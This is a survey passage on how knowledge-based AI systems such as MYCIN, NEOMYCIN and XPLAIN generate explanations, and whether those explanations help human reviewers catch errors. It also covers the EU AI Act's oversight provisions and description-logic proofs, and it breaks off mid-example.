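# Explanations from knowledge-based AI: building them, testing them with users, and finding out whether they help oversight

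## Knowledge-based systems, explanations and human oversight

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that draws conclusions by applying an inference procedure to an explicit store of knowledge. Specialists write that knowledge in a form people can read and edit. It is often a set of if-then rules, but it can also be an ontology (a formal statement of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them), a graph of causes and effects, or a library of past cases. The best-known early examples, the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, gave advice in fields such as medicine. Most AI systems now in use instead learn from data and store what they learn as numerical weights that nobody can read directly.

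Because a knowledge-based system stores its knowledge in a form people can read, it can explain a conclusion by displaying the rules and facts that led to it. One reason designers have wanted such explanations is safety, since a person who sees the grounds for a recommendation may notice that the recommendation is wrong. Only experiments can show whether people do notice.

### The knowledge base and the inference engine

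MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised physicians on which organism was probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977) divides a system of this type into a set of rules, a database of facts and a rule interpreter. The rules and facts form the knowledge base. The interpreter, which most later writers call the inference engine, selects and applies rules.

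Some of MYCIN's knowledge stayed the same for every patient, including medical facts, such as that blood is normally a sterile site, and rules obtained from experts. The rest built up during a consultation, as the user entered facts about the patient and the program added its own deductions. Under Rule 009, one of the experts' rules, if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the genus *Neisseria*. The rule's certainty factor of 0.8 expresses how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

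The interpreter worked by backward chaining: it started from the conclusion it needed and looked for rules that could supply it. In the consultation that Scott and colleagues use as their example, the goal is to identify an organism from a patient's blood. Rule 009 is no help, because this organism is rod-shaped. Rule 003 is more promising, but it compares the organism with the known members of its category, and the data base does not yet contain the category. Finding the category therefore becomes a subgoal, and the interpreter turns to a rule that can conclude one. In paraphrase, Rule 037 runs:

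> IF the organism is Gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it can grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital,
> THEN the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria (certainty 0.8).

The consultation has already settled the first three conditions. The fourth is still open, so it becomes a subgoal. No rule can conclude where a patient caught an infection, so the program asks the user in question 15. If the user replies that the infection began outside hospital, Rule 037 succeeds, the program adds the category to the data base, and the interpreter returns to Rule 003.

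### WHY and HOW

Instead of answering question 15, the user could type WHY. MYCIN first stated how it had interpreted the query, since "why" can mean several things. It then displayed the goal one level up, finding the organism's category, followed by Rule 037 in English. The display separated the three conditions already established from the one still open. It also showed the rule's second, much weaker conclusion, that the organism was *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, with a certainty of 0.1. Typing WHY again moved the display up another level, to Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism.

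HOW led in the other direction. Each line of the display was numbered, and the user could ask how the program had established what was on it. For the claim that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, the program answered that Rule 027 had given this a certainty of 0.8, against 0.2 for an organism that grows only without oxygen. For the Gram stain, it answered "You said so" and referred the user to question 11, where the user had entered the result.

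Two design choices made these answers easy to produce. First, the program built a history tree during the consultation, with one node for each goal. Each node recorded which rules the interpreter had tried, whether each had succeeded, and why any had failed. The record of failures also let MYCIN answer questions such as why it had ruled out streptococcus, by reporting what had stopped the relevant rules. Second, the team wrote all the rules from a library of only 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into English, so a new rule built from these functions needed no explanation text of its own.

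The commands began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the MYCIN project, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realized that displaying the rule in English would give a physician a partial justification for the program's question. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY, and added the history tree and HOW.

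### Explanations from inside and outside the system

WHY and HOW displayed a rule trace, an explanation that lists the rules the system applied. Its great merit is that it shows the same rules the interpreter ran. This is a good initial reason to consider a rule trace faithful, since an explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects how the system reached its output.

Even MYCIN's explanations were not guaranteed to match its reasoning. Its explanation routines could read the rules, but Scott and colleagues did not try to make them read the interpreter's code. Instead, the programmers wrote what they knew about the interpreter into each routine, for instance that it kept a list of the rules that could settle each question. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating the routines, the explanations would have described a procedure that the program no longer followed.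 A faithful explanation can also be medically wrong. If an expert supplied a bad rule, the trace shows that rule, usually without the medical reasons that might expose the error.

A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after a model has given its output, typically because the model is learned and has no readable rules to display. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods of this type, estimate how much each input feature contributed to the output. These estimates can be inaccurate, so someone has to check them against the model, whereas checking a rule trace mostly means checking the knowledge itself.

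Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one case, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all cases. MYCIN offered both, and distinguished them by requiring questions about a particular consultation to name the object in question, such as ORGANISM-1. When a user asked how MYCIN had concluded that ORGANISM-1 was *E. coli*, the program gave a local explanation, listing the three rules responsible and the running certainty after each, which rose from 0.47 to 0.55 and then to 0.74. A user could also ask how MYCIN decides in general that an organism might be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The program then searched the conclusions of its rules, found five that could name this organism, and added that these rules generally used the site of the culture, the Gram stain and the organism's shape. This answer is global in that it holds for every patient, though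 it covers one conclusion and not the whole rule set.

Which kind of explanation is useful depends on the job. A physician judging one recommendation for one patient will mostly want a local explanation. Someone who maintains the program's rules or decides whether it is fit for a hospital needs to know how the program behaves in general.

### Oversight, trust, reliance and acceptance

The MYCIN retrospective lists five reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. These aims can conflict. G. Anthony Gorry, a researcher at M.I.T. whose 1973 essay influenced the group, had asked for explanations that set out the steps and facts of a deduction so that an expert "can correct one or more of them if necessary". Such explanations help the expert find mistakes, while persuasion aims to get the user to agree with the system.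 The retrospective argues that persuasion is sometimes needed because physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on the advice, and so must be convinced that it is sound. This is reasonable when the advice is sound, but a persuasive explanation of unsound advice does harm.

The definition of oversight therefore matters. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it broadly as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system, in which people monitor the system and intervene when needed. The paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by the harm it prevents, and distinguishes several levels of oversight. For example, a radiologist oversees a system in real time by correcting an error in one patient's AI-generated report, while a developer oversees the system as a whole by watching for declining performance over many cases and retraining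 it. Explicit knowledge may well be useful to both, since a developer can repair a faulty rule once somebody has found it.

Here, oversight has a narrower meaning that concerns only the first of these people. We call this person the reviewer, who sees the system's output and can accept, change or reject it. Oversight means that the reviewer detects and corrects the system's errors without discarding its correct outputs. An observer can see whether the reviewer has done this.

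Oversight is easy to confuse with trust, reliance and acceptance. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what a person does with the system's advice. It does not always match trust, since a physician may distrust a program and still follow it at the end of a long shift, or think highly of it and check every answer. Acceptance is the willingness to adopt a system and go on using it. The MYCIN retrospective links acceptance to trust, arguing that users who find the reasoning sensible on a few test cases will be more willing to trust the conclusions on new ones. This helps adoption but can weaken oversight, because the system may be wrong on a new case.

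Leaving aside for a moment what the reviewer puts in place of a rejected output, a single review can end in four ways:

| | Reviewer accepts the output | Reviewer rejects or changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Good advice goes into use | Good advice is lost (under-reliance) |
| **Output is wrong** | The error gets through (over-reliance) | The reviewer catches the error |

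Suppose that 90 of a system's 100 recommendations are correct. A reviewer who accepts everything misses all ten errors, while one who rejects everything catches them but also discards the 90 correct recommendations. Now suppose an explanation makes reviewers warier in general, and they reject 20 recommendations roughly at random. They will catch about two errors but also reject about 18 correct recommendations. Counting only the errors caught would make this look like an improvement. Oversight improves when reviewers get better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, so an evaluation has to count both the errors they catch and the correct recommendations they reject.

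A person who catches an error may still fail to correct it. For example, a physician who rightly rejects MYCIN's choice of drug may then prescribe another unsuitable one. Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases, and that poorly designed arrangements can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real power to prevent it.

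### What the EU AI Act requires

These distinctions now have some practical weight in European law. The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit, law enforcement and medicine. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 86 applies when a deployer relies on the output of certain high-risk systems for a decision with legal or similarly significant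 effects. An affected person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 14 describes automation bias in terms of reliance, which is a behaviour. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) glosses it as "overtrust in AI outputs", which is an attitude. A provider who took that gloss literally might give reviewers a trust questionnaire and learn little about whether they override wrong outputs. Article 14 requires that the system enable reviewers to oversee it, but does not set a share of errors they must catch.

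Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety legislation in Annex I. Medical devices are in the second group, so a modern successor to MYCIN would probably have until 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay to late technical standards and missing guidance. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note for businesses, notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. The same regulation includes "expert and knowledge-based systems" in its list of AI technologies for the bodies that will assess high-risk systems, so lawmakers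 evidently expect the Act to apply to some of them.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. On a plain reading, then, the right to an explanation already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems under Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much anyone can do with the right before then.

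### When an explanation might help

The law assumes that people who can interpret a system's output are better placed to correct it. To test this assumption for explanations drawn from explicit knowledge, we need to know when they help a reviewer reject the system's wrong outputs and keep the correct ones.

MYCIN's example suggests that the answer depends on where the error is. If the user had misread the laboratory report and entered the wrong Gram stain, HOW would trace the claim back to question 11, and a reviewer with the report could find the mistake in seconds. If instead Rule 037 were wrong, or the knowledge base had no rule for the organism making the patient ill, the display would look just as orderly. Only a reviewer who already knew the microbiology and took the time to think about it would have grounds to object, and a less confident reviewer might see the neat chain of rules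 and drop a correct suspicion.

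## Deciding what knowledge the system must hold

A system can explain only what it represents. MYCIN could display its rules in English, but it could not explain why a rule was right, because nobody had entered the reason. The builders of a knowledge-based system therefore have to decide early which reasons a reviewer will need, since better wording will not supply missing reasons later.

### The tetracycline rule

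When William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975, one rule puzzled him so much that he wrote an essay about it, he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993). *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives the rule as "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." He understood every word but could not see why the rule was correct.

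Suppose MYCIN leaves the antibiotic tetracycline out of its recommendation for a six-year-old, and the doctor asks why. A rule trace can show that the patient is six and that a rule excludes tetracycline for patients under eight. The doctor learns from this which rule applied, but not whether the rule suits this child.

Clancey fills in the steps that the rule skips:

> tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds in growing bone (chelation) → the permanent teeth discolour → an undesirable change to the body → do not give tetracycline

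MYCIN contained none of the intermediate steps. It did not need them to choose drugs, because they are the same for every child. They start to matter when a case is unusual. If the child has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the best drug available, the infection may kill the child and the drug will not. As Clancey points out, a doctor who knows the reason for the rule may then decide to break it. A doctor who sees only the rule cannot tell whether the harm is stained teeth or liver failure. (The example illustrates a program of the 1970s and is not prescribing advice.)

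A rule's domain rationale is the reason the rule is right. Here it helps a reviewer tell the rare case where the system's output is wrong from the many where it is correct.

A rationale has no natural stopping point. The rationale for the tetracycline rule, for example, could go on to explain which ions take part in the chelation, and then the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggests that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches a pattern they already know. Most of MYCIN's rules against giving a drug come down to some undesirable change in the body, such as black teeth, and people already understand why that is undesirable. For oversight, a stricter test seems better: the rationale should stop at the level where a reviewer could recognize an exception. The tetracycline rationale must therefore name the harm and show how serious it is, but it can leave out the chemistry.

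Many rules need much less. Clancey sorts the grounds for MYCIN's rules into four kinds. Some rules identify a thing by its properties, some follow from a definition, and some state ordinary facts about the world, such as that a male patient is not pregnant. For these three kinds, it is enough to say which kind a rule belongs to. Rules of the fourth kind rest on a causal process and need the fuller treatment, so a builder can save the effort for them.

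### Structural, strategic and support knowledge

Clancey ran into these gaps while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Students kept needing things that the rules did not contain, and he divided the missing material into structural, strategic and support knowledge. A rule that Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, take apart contains traces of all three. In paraphrase:

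> IF the infection is meningitis, and it is bacterial, and there is only circumstantial evidence, and the patient is at least 17, and the patient is an alcoholic,
> THEN there is evidence that *Diplococcus pneumoniae* is causing the meningitis.

Support knowledge is the domain rationale. For example, alcoholics tend to breathe in their own secretions, which carry organisms from the mouth to the lungs, and their defences against infection are weaker.

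Structural knowledge consists of the categories that organize the field. For example, bacterial meningitis is a type of meningitis, and alcoholism is one of several conditions that make a patient susceptible to unusual infections. MYCIN had no such hierarchy. Its knowledge base did not even contain the fact that *Diplococcus pneumoniae* is a bacterium.

Strategic knowledge is the plan for working through a problem. In this rule it is implicit in the order of the conditions. The program has to establish that there is meningitis before it tests whether the meningitis is bacterial, so it works from general causes to specific ones. The age condition comes before the one about alcoholism so that the program never asks whether a small child drinks. MYCIN treated all five conditions alike, so a reader of the trace would have to work out that only the last is medical evidence for this organism. Elsewhere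 the order was arbitrary, as when MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order the team had typed them in.

NEOMYCIN, the system that Clancey and Letsinger built in response, stored these things separately. It had a hierarchy of causes of disease, a network of causal rules, and "screening" rules for everyday facts such as the one about children and alcohol. The strategy went into meta-rules, which are rules about what to do next that mention no particular disease. For example, when two diseases under consideration differ in some feature, such as how far they spread, one meta-rule makes the program ask a question that distinguishes them. Writing such principles once also removed a lot of repetition. MYCIN repeated the principle for weighing circumstantial evidence against laboratory evidence in 40 separate pairs of rules.

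The most useful change for a reviewer was probably the wider range of diseases. MYCIN considered only two types of infection, and the user had to suspect one of them before consulting it. NEOMYCIN started from complaints such as headache and fever, and its hierarchy included non-infectious causes such as tumours and poisons. MYCIN's knowledge base had no entry for a brain tumour, so no trace could have pointed to one. A reviewer who can see the list of competing diagnoses can at least ask why the program dropped one of them.

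NEOMYCIN represented support knowledge less fully. It kept the experts' shortcuts as rules and stored the intermediate steps alongside them as text, which the program could display but not reason with. If someone changed a rule, nothing guaranteed that its text would still fit.

### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, dealt with this weakness by generating the program and its reasons from the same source. His test case was a program from M.I.T. that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The difference between a helpful dose and a poisonous one is small, and some patients are more sensitive to the drug than others.

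In 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the original adviser and say aloud any questions that occurred to them. The trials were informal, and he did not analyse them statistically. The program could answer questions about method, such as how it had calculated a figure, but users also asked about reasons. When one asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, Swartout had to explain in person that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

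The old adviser produced its explanations by translating its own code. When users asked how it dealt with calcium, it said that if the blood level was above 10, it set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added the condition to a list of reasons. If they asked why it wanted to know the calcium level, it said it was checking sensitivities in order to begin therapy. It could not add that high calcium makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. The programmers had used that fact when they wrote the code, but the code did not need to contain it to run.

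Swartout's solution was to have another program write the adviser and keep a record of how it did so. The system, called XPLAIN, worked as follows:

1. The builder enters a domain model, which is a network of causes and effects. In it, high calcium, low potassium and digitalis each increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm.
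2. The builder also enters domain principles, which are general methods of treatment. One has the goal of anticipating a drug's toxicity. It contains a causal pattern, in which some finding causes a dangerous change that too much of the drug also causes. It also contains a method: if the finding is present, reduce the dose, and otherwise maintain it.
3. An automatic programmer, the "writer", starts from the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals. When it reaches the goal of anticipating toxicity, it compares the principle's causal pattern with the domain model and finds two matches, high calcium and low potassium.
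4. For each match it fills in the blanks in the method. This yields one instruction to reduce the dose of digitalis if calcium is high and another to reduce it if potassium is low. It also settles what to do when both are present, which is to make both reductions.
5. It continues until every goal has become an operation that the computer can carry out directly, and it saves the whole tree of goals.
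6. When a user asks why, a text generator finds the current step in the tree. It states the goal above that step, then the causal facts that matched the pattern, and then the method.

When the new adviser asked for the potassium level and the user typed "why", it answered that it was anticipating toxicity. It explained that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. It asked about calcium next, and its explanation for that question was shorter and pointed out the similarity to potassium.

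The instruction and its rationale come from the same facts, so they cannot become inconsistent as a rule and a separately written note can. The rationale accurately describes how the program came to be written. If a medical claim is wrong, a specialist can now see it and dispute it.

Rebuilding the adviser also led to a correction. The old version multiplied the dose by 0.67 for patients with a severely underactive thyroid, and it counted thyroid function and advanced age among the factors that make a patient sensitive to digitalis. Swartout came to think that this classification was a mistake, because an underactive thyroid and old age both tend to impair the kidneys and so slow the drug's removal. He does not report what prompted the change. But XPLAIN's principle requires a causal path from a finding to the same dangerous change that the drug causes, and anyone trying to draw that path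 for old age would have noticed that it was missing.

XPLAIN reproduced major portions of the old adviser. In Swartout's sample dialogue, the explanations give a reason for reducing the dose but none for the size of the reduction. A reviewer could use them to catch a reduction made for a bad reason, but not one that was twice as large as it should be.

### Explainable Expert Systems

A follow-up project at the University of Southern California turned XPLAIN's approach into a general framework. Paris's final report on the project, *Explainable Expert Systems*, lists three faults in earlier systems: their rules mixed facts, methods and terminology together, they kept no record of their design, and they could explain each thing in only one way. The new framework stored general methods as plans and defined every term in them. If no plan fitted a goal, the program used the definitions to restate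 the goal in equivalent terms until a plan fitted, and it recorded each restatement.

One prototype advised programmers on how to improve their Lisp code. It might recommend replacing the command "setq" with "setf". If the user asked why, it replied that this was a change that makes programs easier to maintain. If the user asked why again, it gave the definition behind this claim, which was that such changes replace a command with a more general one, and added that "setf" can assign a value to more kinds of variable than "setq" can. The user could then ask what a term meant, and request an example if the definition did not help.

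Paris concedes that some programmers will not think this replacement makes a program easier to maintain, and argues that the rationale is critical for these users. It lets them agree that "setf" is more general but deny that generality helps with maintenance, and so reject the recommendation for a specific reason. A rule that only told them to replace one command with the other would not have given them that reason.

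Definitions also guard against errors in the data users enter. In Swartout's trials, one user hesitated when asked whether the patient's renal function was stable, because the kidneys were working badly but not getting worse. XPLAIN did not address such confusions. If a user misunderstands "stable", the dose can be wrong even if every later step is correct.

### Fitting the detail to the reader

A causal network can contain more steps than a reader wants. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a prototype that chose which concepts to mention. Each concept had a complexity score and an importance score, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program mentioned concepts whose complexity was between the user's level and two points above it. It also always included the two ends of the chain and any concept whose importance was at least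 two points above the user's level.

Their example explains how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones. At level 3, the explanation included one intermediate step, high calcium in the blood. A request for more detail raised the ceiling from 5 to 7 and added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. At level 6, the explanation also included the cells that break down bone. High blood calcium, with a complexity of 3, would have been too elementary to include at this level, but its importance of 8 kept it in.

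Some of their explanations traced an effect back to its cause, and these seem especially useful for oversight. Bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The program generated an explanation of how this breakdown produces bilirubin, with a warning that the mother's blood could also produce it after an injury or an earlier amniocentesis (a test in which a doctor draws some of the fluid with a needle). A reviewer who knows that the patient had an amniocentesis last week has a specific reason to doubt the conclusion.

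Adjustable detail also has a drawback, since readers cannot object to a step that the program leaves out. This prototype scored concepts by how hard they were and how central they were to the topic. A builder who cares about oversight could instead give high importance to the steps that fail most often, so that every user sees them.

### What each representation can answer

Reviewers mostly ask four kinds of questions: why the system gave an output, why it did not give a different one, what the output would be if an input changed, and what authority, such as a clinical guideline or a named expert, supports a piece of knowledge.

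A rule trace can answer some of these questions with little extra work. Tong, in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, added explanations to a machine-translation program without giving it any deeper knowledge. The trace was enough to answer "why" questions. It was also enough for "what if" questions, because the program could return to an earlier point, change a value and run again. The system also recorded each rule's author and the date of its last change. These records partly address the question of authority, but they don't show what evidence the author had.

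"Why not" questions are harder to answer. In *Explanation and dialogue*, Gilbert (1989) notes that a typical trace records only the rules that fired. MYCIN also recorded its failures, but Gilbert argues that such a record would not be enough in general. A conclusion can fail to follow for indefinitely many reasons, and the system needs a way to pick out the few that matter to the person asking.

The table compares six representations, most of which have come up already. A Bayesian network attaches probabilities to the links between variables. An argumentation framework stores arguments for and against conclusions and records which arguments defeat which. A system with stored cases finds the past case most similar to the new one and reuses or adapts its solution. A knowledge graph stores many separate facts as links between named things, such as a drug and a disease it treats.

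| Representation | Questions it can answer | Errors a reviewer could see | Cost to build and maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production rules (if-then rules) | Why: yes, through a rule trace. Why not: partly, given a record of failed rules. What if: yes, by running again. Authority: only with a source on each rule. | Wrong inputs; a rule the reviewer already knows to be bad. With a rationale attached, also a rule that does not suit the case. | Single rules are cheap. Changes become expensive if nobody recorded what each condition was for. |
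| Ontologies | Why: yes, for why something belongs to a category. Why not: often, by naming the unmet condition. What if: yes, by changing a statement. Authority: only with a source on each definition. | Wrong classifications; contradictions; terms that the user understood differently. | Experts must agree on definitions, and a change to one affects everything built on it. |
| Causal or Bayesian networks | Why: yes, through causes or the findings that raised a probability. Why not: yes, through contrary findings and rival causes. What if: yes, and for the effects of actions if the links are causal. Authority: only with a source on each link and number. | Missing or reversed causes; neglected alternatives; implausible probabilities. | High. Many probabilities are hard to obtain, and they differ between populations. |
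| Argumentation frameworks | Why: yes, through the winning arguments. Why not: yes, through the argument that defeated the alternative. What if: yes, by adding or removing an argument. Authority: yes, if each argument names its source. | Overlooked exceptions; missing counterarguments; a weak argument that defeats a strong one. | Experts must write down objections as well as rules, and decide which prevail. |
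| Stored cases | Why: partly, by showing a precedent. Why not: partly, by showing a similar case that ended differently. What if: yes, by changing a feature and searching again. Authority: the record of the earlier case. | Superficial matches; a relevant difference between the cases; obsolete practice. | Low where good records exist. Someone must define similarity and remove outdated cases. |
| Knowledge graphs | Why: partly, through a path of linked facts. Why not: poorly, since a missing link may only mean that nobody recorded it. What if: little, unless rules are added. Authority: yes, if each fact keeps its source. | False or outdated facts; two things confused under one name; poor sources. | Software can collect facts in bulk, but people must keep correcting and updating them. |

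The question of authority depends much less on the representation than on whether the builder attaches a source to each item, and any of the six representations can hold a source. Builders also often combine representations, as in XPLAIN, which used a causal network and general methods.

Causal networks are a strong choice where reviewers must judge exceptions. Lacave and Diez (2004) argue in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* that people tend to think in causes and effects, and so find causal models easier to build, change and understand. Causal models can also predict the effects of an action. But they also found that these explanation methods had rarely been used in real applications, and that most expert systems of the time gave worse explanations than MYCIN had.

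### The cost of acquiring and maintaining knowledge

The work involved is a large part of the reason. *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models* (Birmingham and Klinker, 1993) calls the demands on experts and knowledge engineers (the people who turn expertise into rules) a central problem in building and maintaining expert systems. Darlington, reviewing explanation in healthcare systems, observes that builders usually record the rules of thumb that are enough to solve the problem. Recording the rationale as well takes extra work and doesn't improve the system's answers on ordinary cases.

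Leaving out the knowledge behind a system's design only postpones some of the work. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reports that people other than the original authors had difficulty modifying MYCIN's rules. Rewriting the rules for NEOMYCIN took many hours with those authors, who had to reconstruct what each condition was for. Neches, Swartout and Moore, in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, attribute both poor explanations and difficult maintenance to a failure to record this knowledge. XPLAIN's program writer and text generator were also reusable, so a builder moving to another field of medicine would have had to replace only the domain model and the principles.

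Probabilities are a separate expense. To reason from an effect back to its cause, a Bayesian network uses Bayes' rule:

> P(causeᵢ | effect) = P(effect | causeᵢ) × P(causeᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ [P(effect | causeⱼ) × P(causeⱼ)]

The sum runs over every possible cause, so the builder needs to know how common each one is and how often it produces the effect. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that these figures are usually unavailable in medicine and depend on the place and on how doctors have already screened the patients. In the bilirubin example, suppose for illustration that the breakdown of fetal blood cells produces the finding in 90% of cases and maternal blood in 30%, and that these are the only causes and never occur together. In a specialist clinic where each affects 10% of patients, the probability that breakdown caused the finding is 75%. In a general clinic where breakdown affects only 1% and maternal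 blood still affects 10%, it is 23%. The causal links are the same in both clinics, so a reviewer who checked only the links would not notice if the general clinic used the specialist clinic's figures. Wallis and Shortliffe preferred to ask the expert directly for the strength of each inference, which takes less work but gives the reviewer a number that is harder to check.

All these reports date from when engineers gathered knowledge by interviewing experts. Language models can now draft rules and causal links from textbooks and guidelines, so the first version probably takes much less work. Experts still have to check the draft, and a wrong rule with a fluent rationale may be harder to spot than a missing rule.

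### When the written knowledge is wrong

But the written knowledge may be false, incomplete or a tidied version of what experts do. In one of Clancey's examples, medical students long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research has discredited the explanation, though the sign remains useful. A system that displayed this rationale would give a false reason for a sound rule, and a reviewer who reasoned from it about an unusual case could reach the wrong conclusion.

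Omissions are worse because users see nothing on the screen to dispute. Wallis and Shortliffe acknowledge that their kidney-stone chain leaves out how parathyroid hormone makes the kidney retain calcium, an effect that works against the rest of the chain. The system would not show this effect at any level of detail.

Experts may also be unable to give the real reasons. Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, and that their attempts were slow and tentative. In his 1993 retrospective, he criticizes the MYCIN group for assuming that experts carry finished knowledge in their heads and that engineers only copy it down. He had come to see a knowledge base as a model that people build for a purpose, and a rationale as a record of design choices. On this view, a good rationale also states what was wrong with the previous version and where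 the current one is known to fail.

The objection is right that a displayed rationale does not prove that the output is correct, but the rationale can still be useful. In NEOMYCIN's published sample case, the program asks whether the patient has ever been to an area where the fungus *Coccidioides* is common, and stops pursuing that infection when the user answers no. Clancey describes an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, where unusual winds had carried the organism from the San Joaquin Valley to people who had never visited the valley. A rule about travel fails for these patients, but a doctor who can see that travel matters only as a sign of exposure might realize that the wind could have exposed them too. The written model left out the wind because nobody had thought of it, but it contained enough for a knowledgeable reader to find the gap.

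### From errors to a representation

It therefore makes sense to begin with the errors that reviewers need to catch, and to choose the representation last.

1. List the errors that would do harm and that a reviewer is in a position to notice. Past incidents are one source. Clancey suggests another when he writes that, looking back, he would have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic, and to explain why it failed.
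2. For each error, write down the question whose answer would expose it. Check that the reviewer will have something to compare the answer with, such as the laboratory report or a knowledge of the disease.
3. Choose the cheapest representation that can answer those questions, and add sources and dates where authority is in doubt.
4. Before building anything, take some outputs known to be wrong and write out by hand the explanations that the representation would produce. If they look just like the explanations for correct outputs, some necessary knowledge is missing.

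For a digitalis adviser, the first three steps might produce a list like this:

| Error | Question that would expose it | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed the wrong potassium level | Which inputs led to this dose? | A rule trace |
| The user misunderstood "stable renal function" | What does this term mean here? | Defined terms, as in an ontology |
| The program reduced the dose for a condition that does not matter in this patient | Why does this condition call for a lower dose? | A causal model |
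| The program ignored a condition that does matter | Why did this condition not change the dose? | A causal model and a record of what the program considered |
| A threshold is out of date | On what authority does the program use this figure? | A source and date for each rule |

A hospital worried mainly about typing errors could stop after the first row and would not need to build a causal model. Some errors will have no row because no question a reviewer would think to ask could expose them. A disease missing from the knowledge base is often one of these, and so is a dose that is slightly too high for every patient. These errors need safeguards other than explanation, such as a firm limit on which patients the system may advise on, or regular checks of its doses against patients' results.

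## Turning logical inferences into explanations people can follow

An ontology can imply things its developers didn't intend. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) takes an example from research on SNOMED CT, a large medical ontology, which implied that any amputation of a finger was also an amputation of the whole hand. A reviewer can see that this is wrong, but the cause is somewhere in the definitions, and there are far too many to read through.

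MYCIN could answer a WHY question by displaying a rule, because experts had written each rule as a step that a doctor could read. A reasoner, the program that works out what follows from an ontology, often gives only the conclusion. The builder then needs a way to find the few statements behind the conclusion and show how they lead to it. Much of the recent research on this comes from one group at TU Dresden in Germany, which has built the tools and tested proofs on people.

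### Justifications and proofs

People usually write ontologies in a description logic, a formal language for stating how categories and relations are connected. Let O be the ontology, a finite set of statements, and write O ⊨ α if the statement α must be true whenever every statement in O is true.

- A justification for α is a set J ⊆ O such that J ⊨ α, and such that no smaller subset of J entails α.
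- A proof of α is a finite tree of statements. The conclusion α is at the root, and the leaves are statements from O or trivial truths. Every other statement follows from the ones directly above it.

A justification is a set of statements that together imply the conclusion, but no longer do so if any one is removed. A proof also shows the steps from those statements to the conclusion.

Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, in *In the Head of the Beholder*, give a small example:

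| | In words | In description-logic notation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every A has an r. | A ⊑ ∃r.⊤ |
| 2 | Every r of an A is both a B and a C. | A ⊑ ∀r.(B ⊓ C) |
| 3 | Nothing is both a B and a C. | B ⊓ C ⊑ ⊥ |
| Conclusion | There can be no A. | A ⊑ ⊥ |

The justification consists of statements 1 to 3, and the reader has to work out how they interact. Statement 1 is easy to overlook, because statement 2 sounds as if it already guarantees that an A has an r. But in description logic, "every r of an A is a B" is true of an A that has no r at all, so without statement 1 there could be As. The proof adds the intermediate step that statements 1 and 2 together imply "every A has an r that is both a B and a C", which statement 3 rules out.

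Borgwardt and colleagues used a similar example with real words. Their ontology implied that there are no cell cultures, and the short proof ran roughly as follows:

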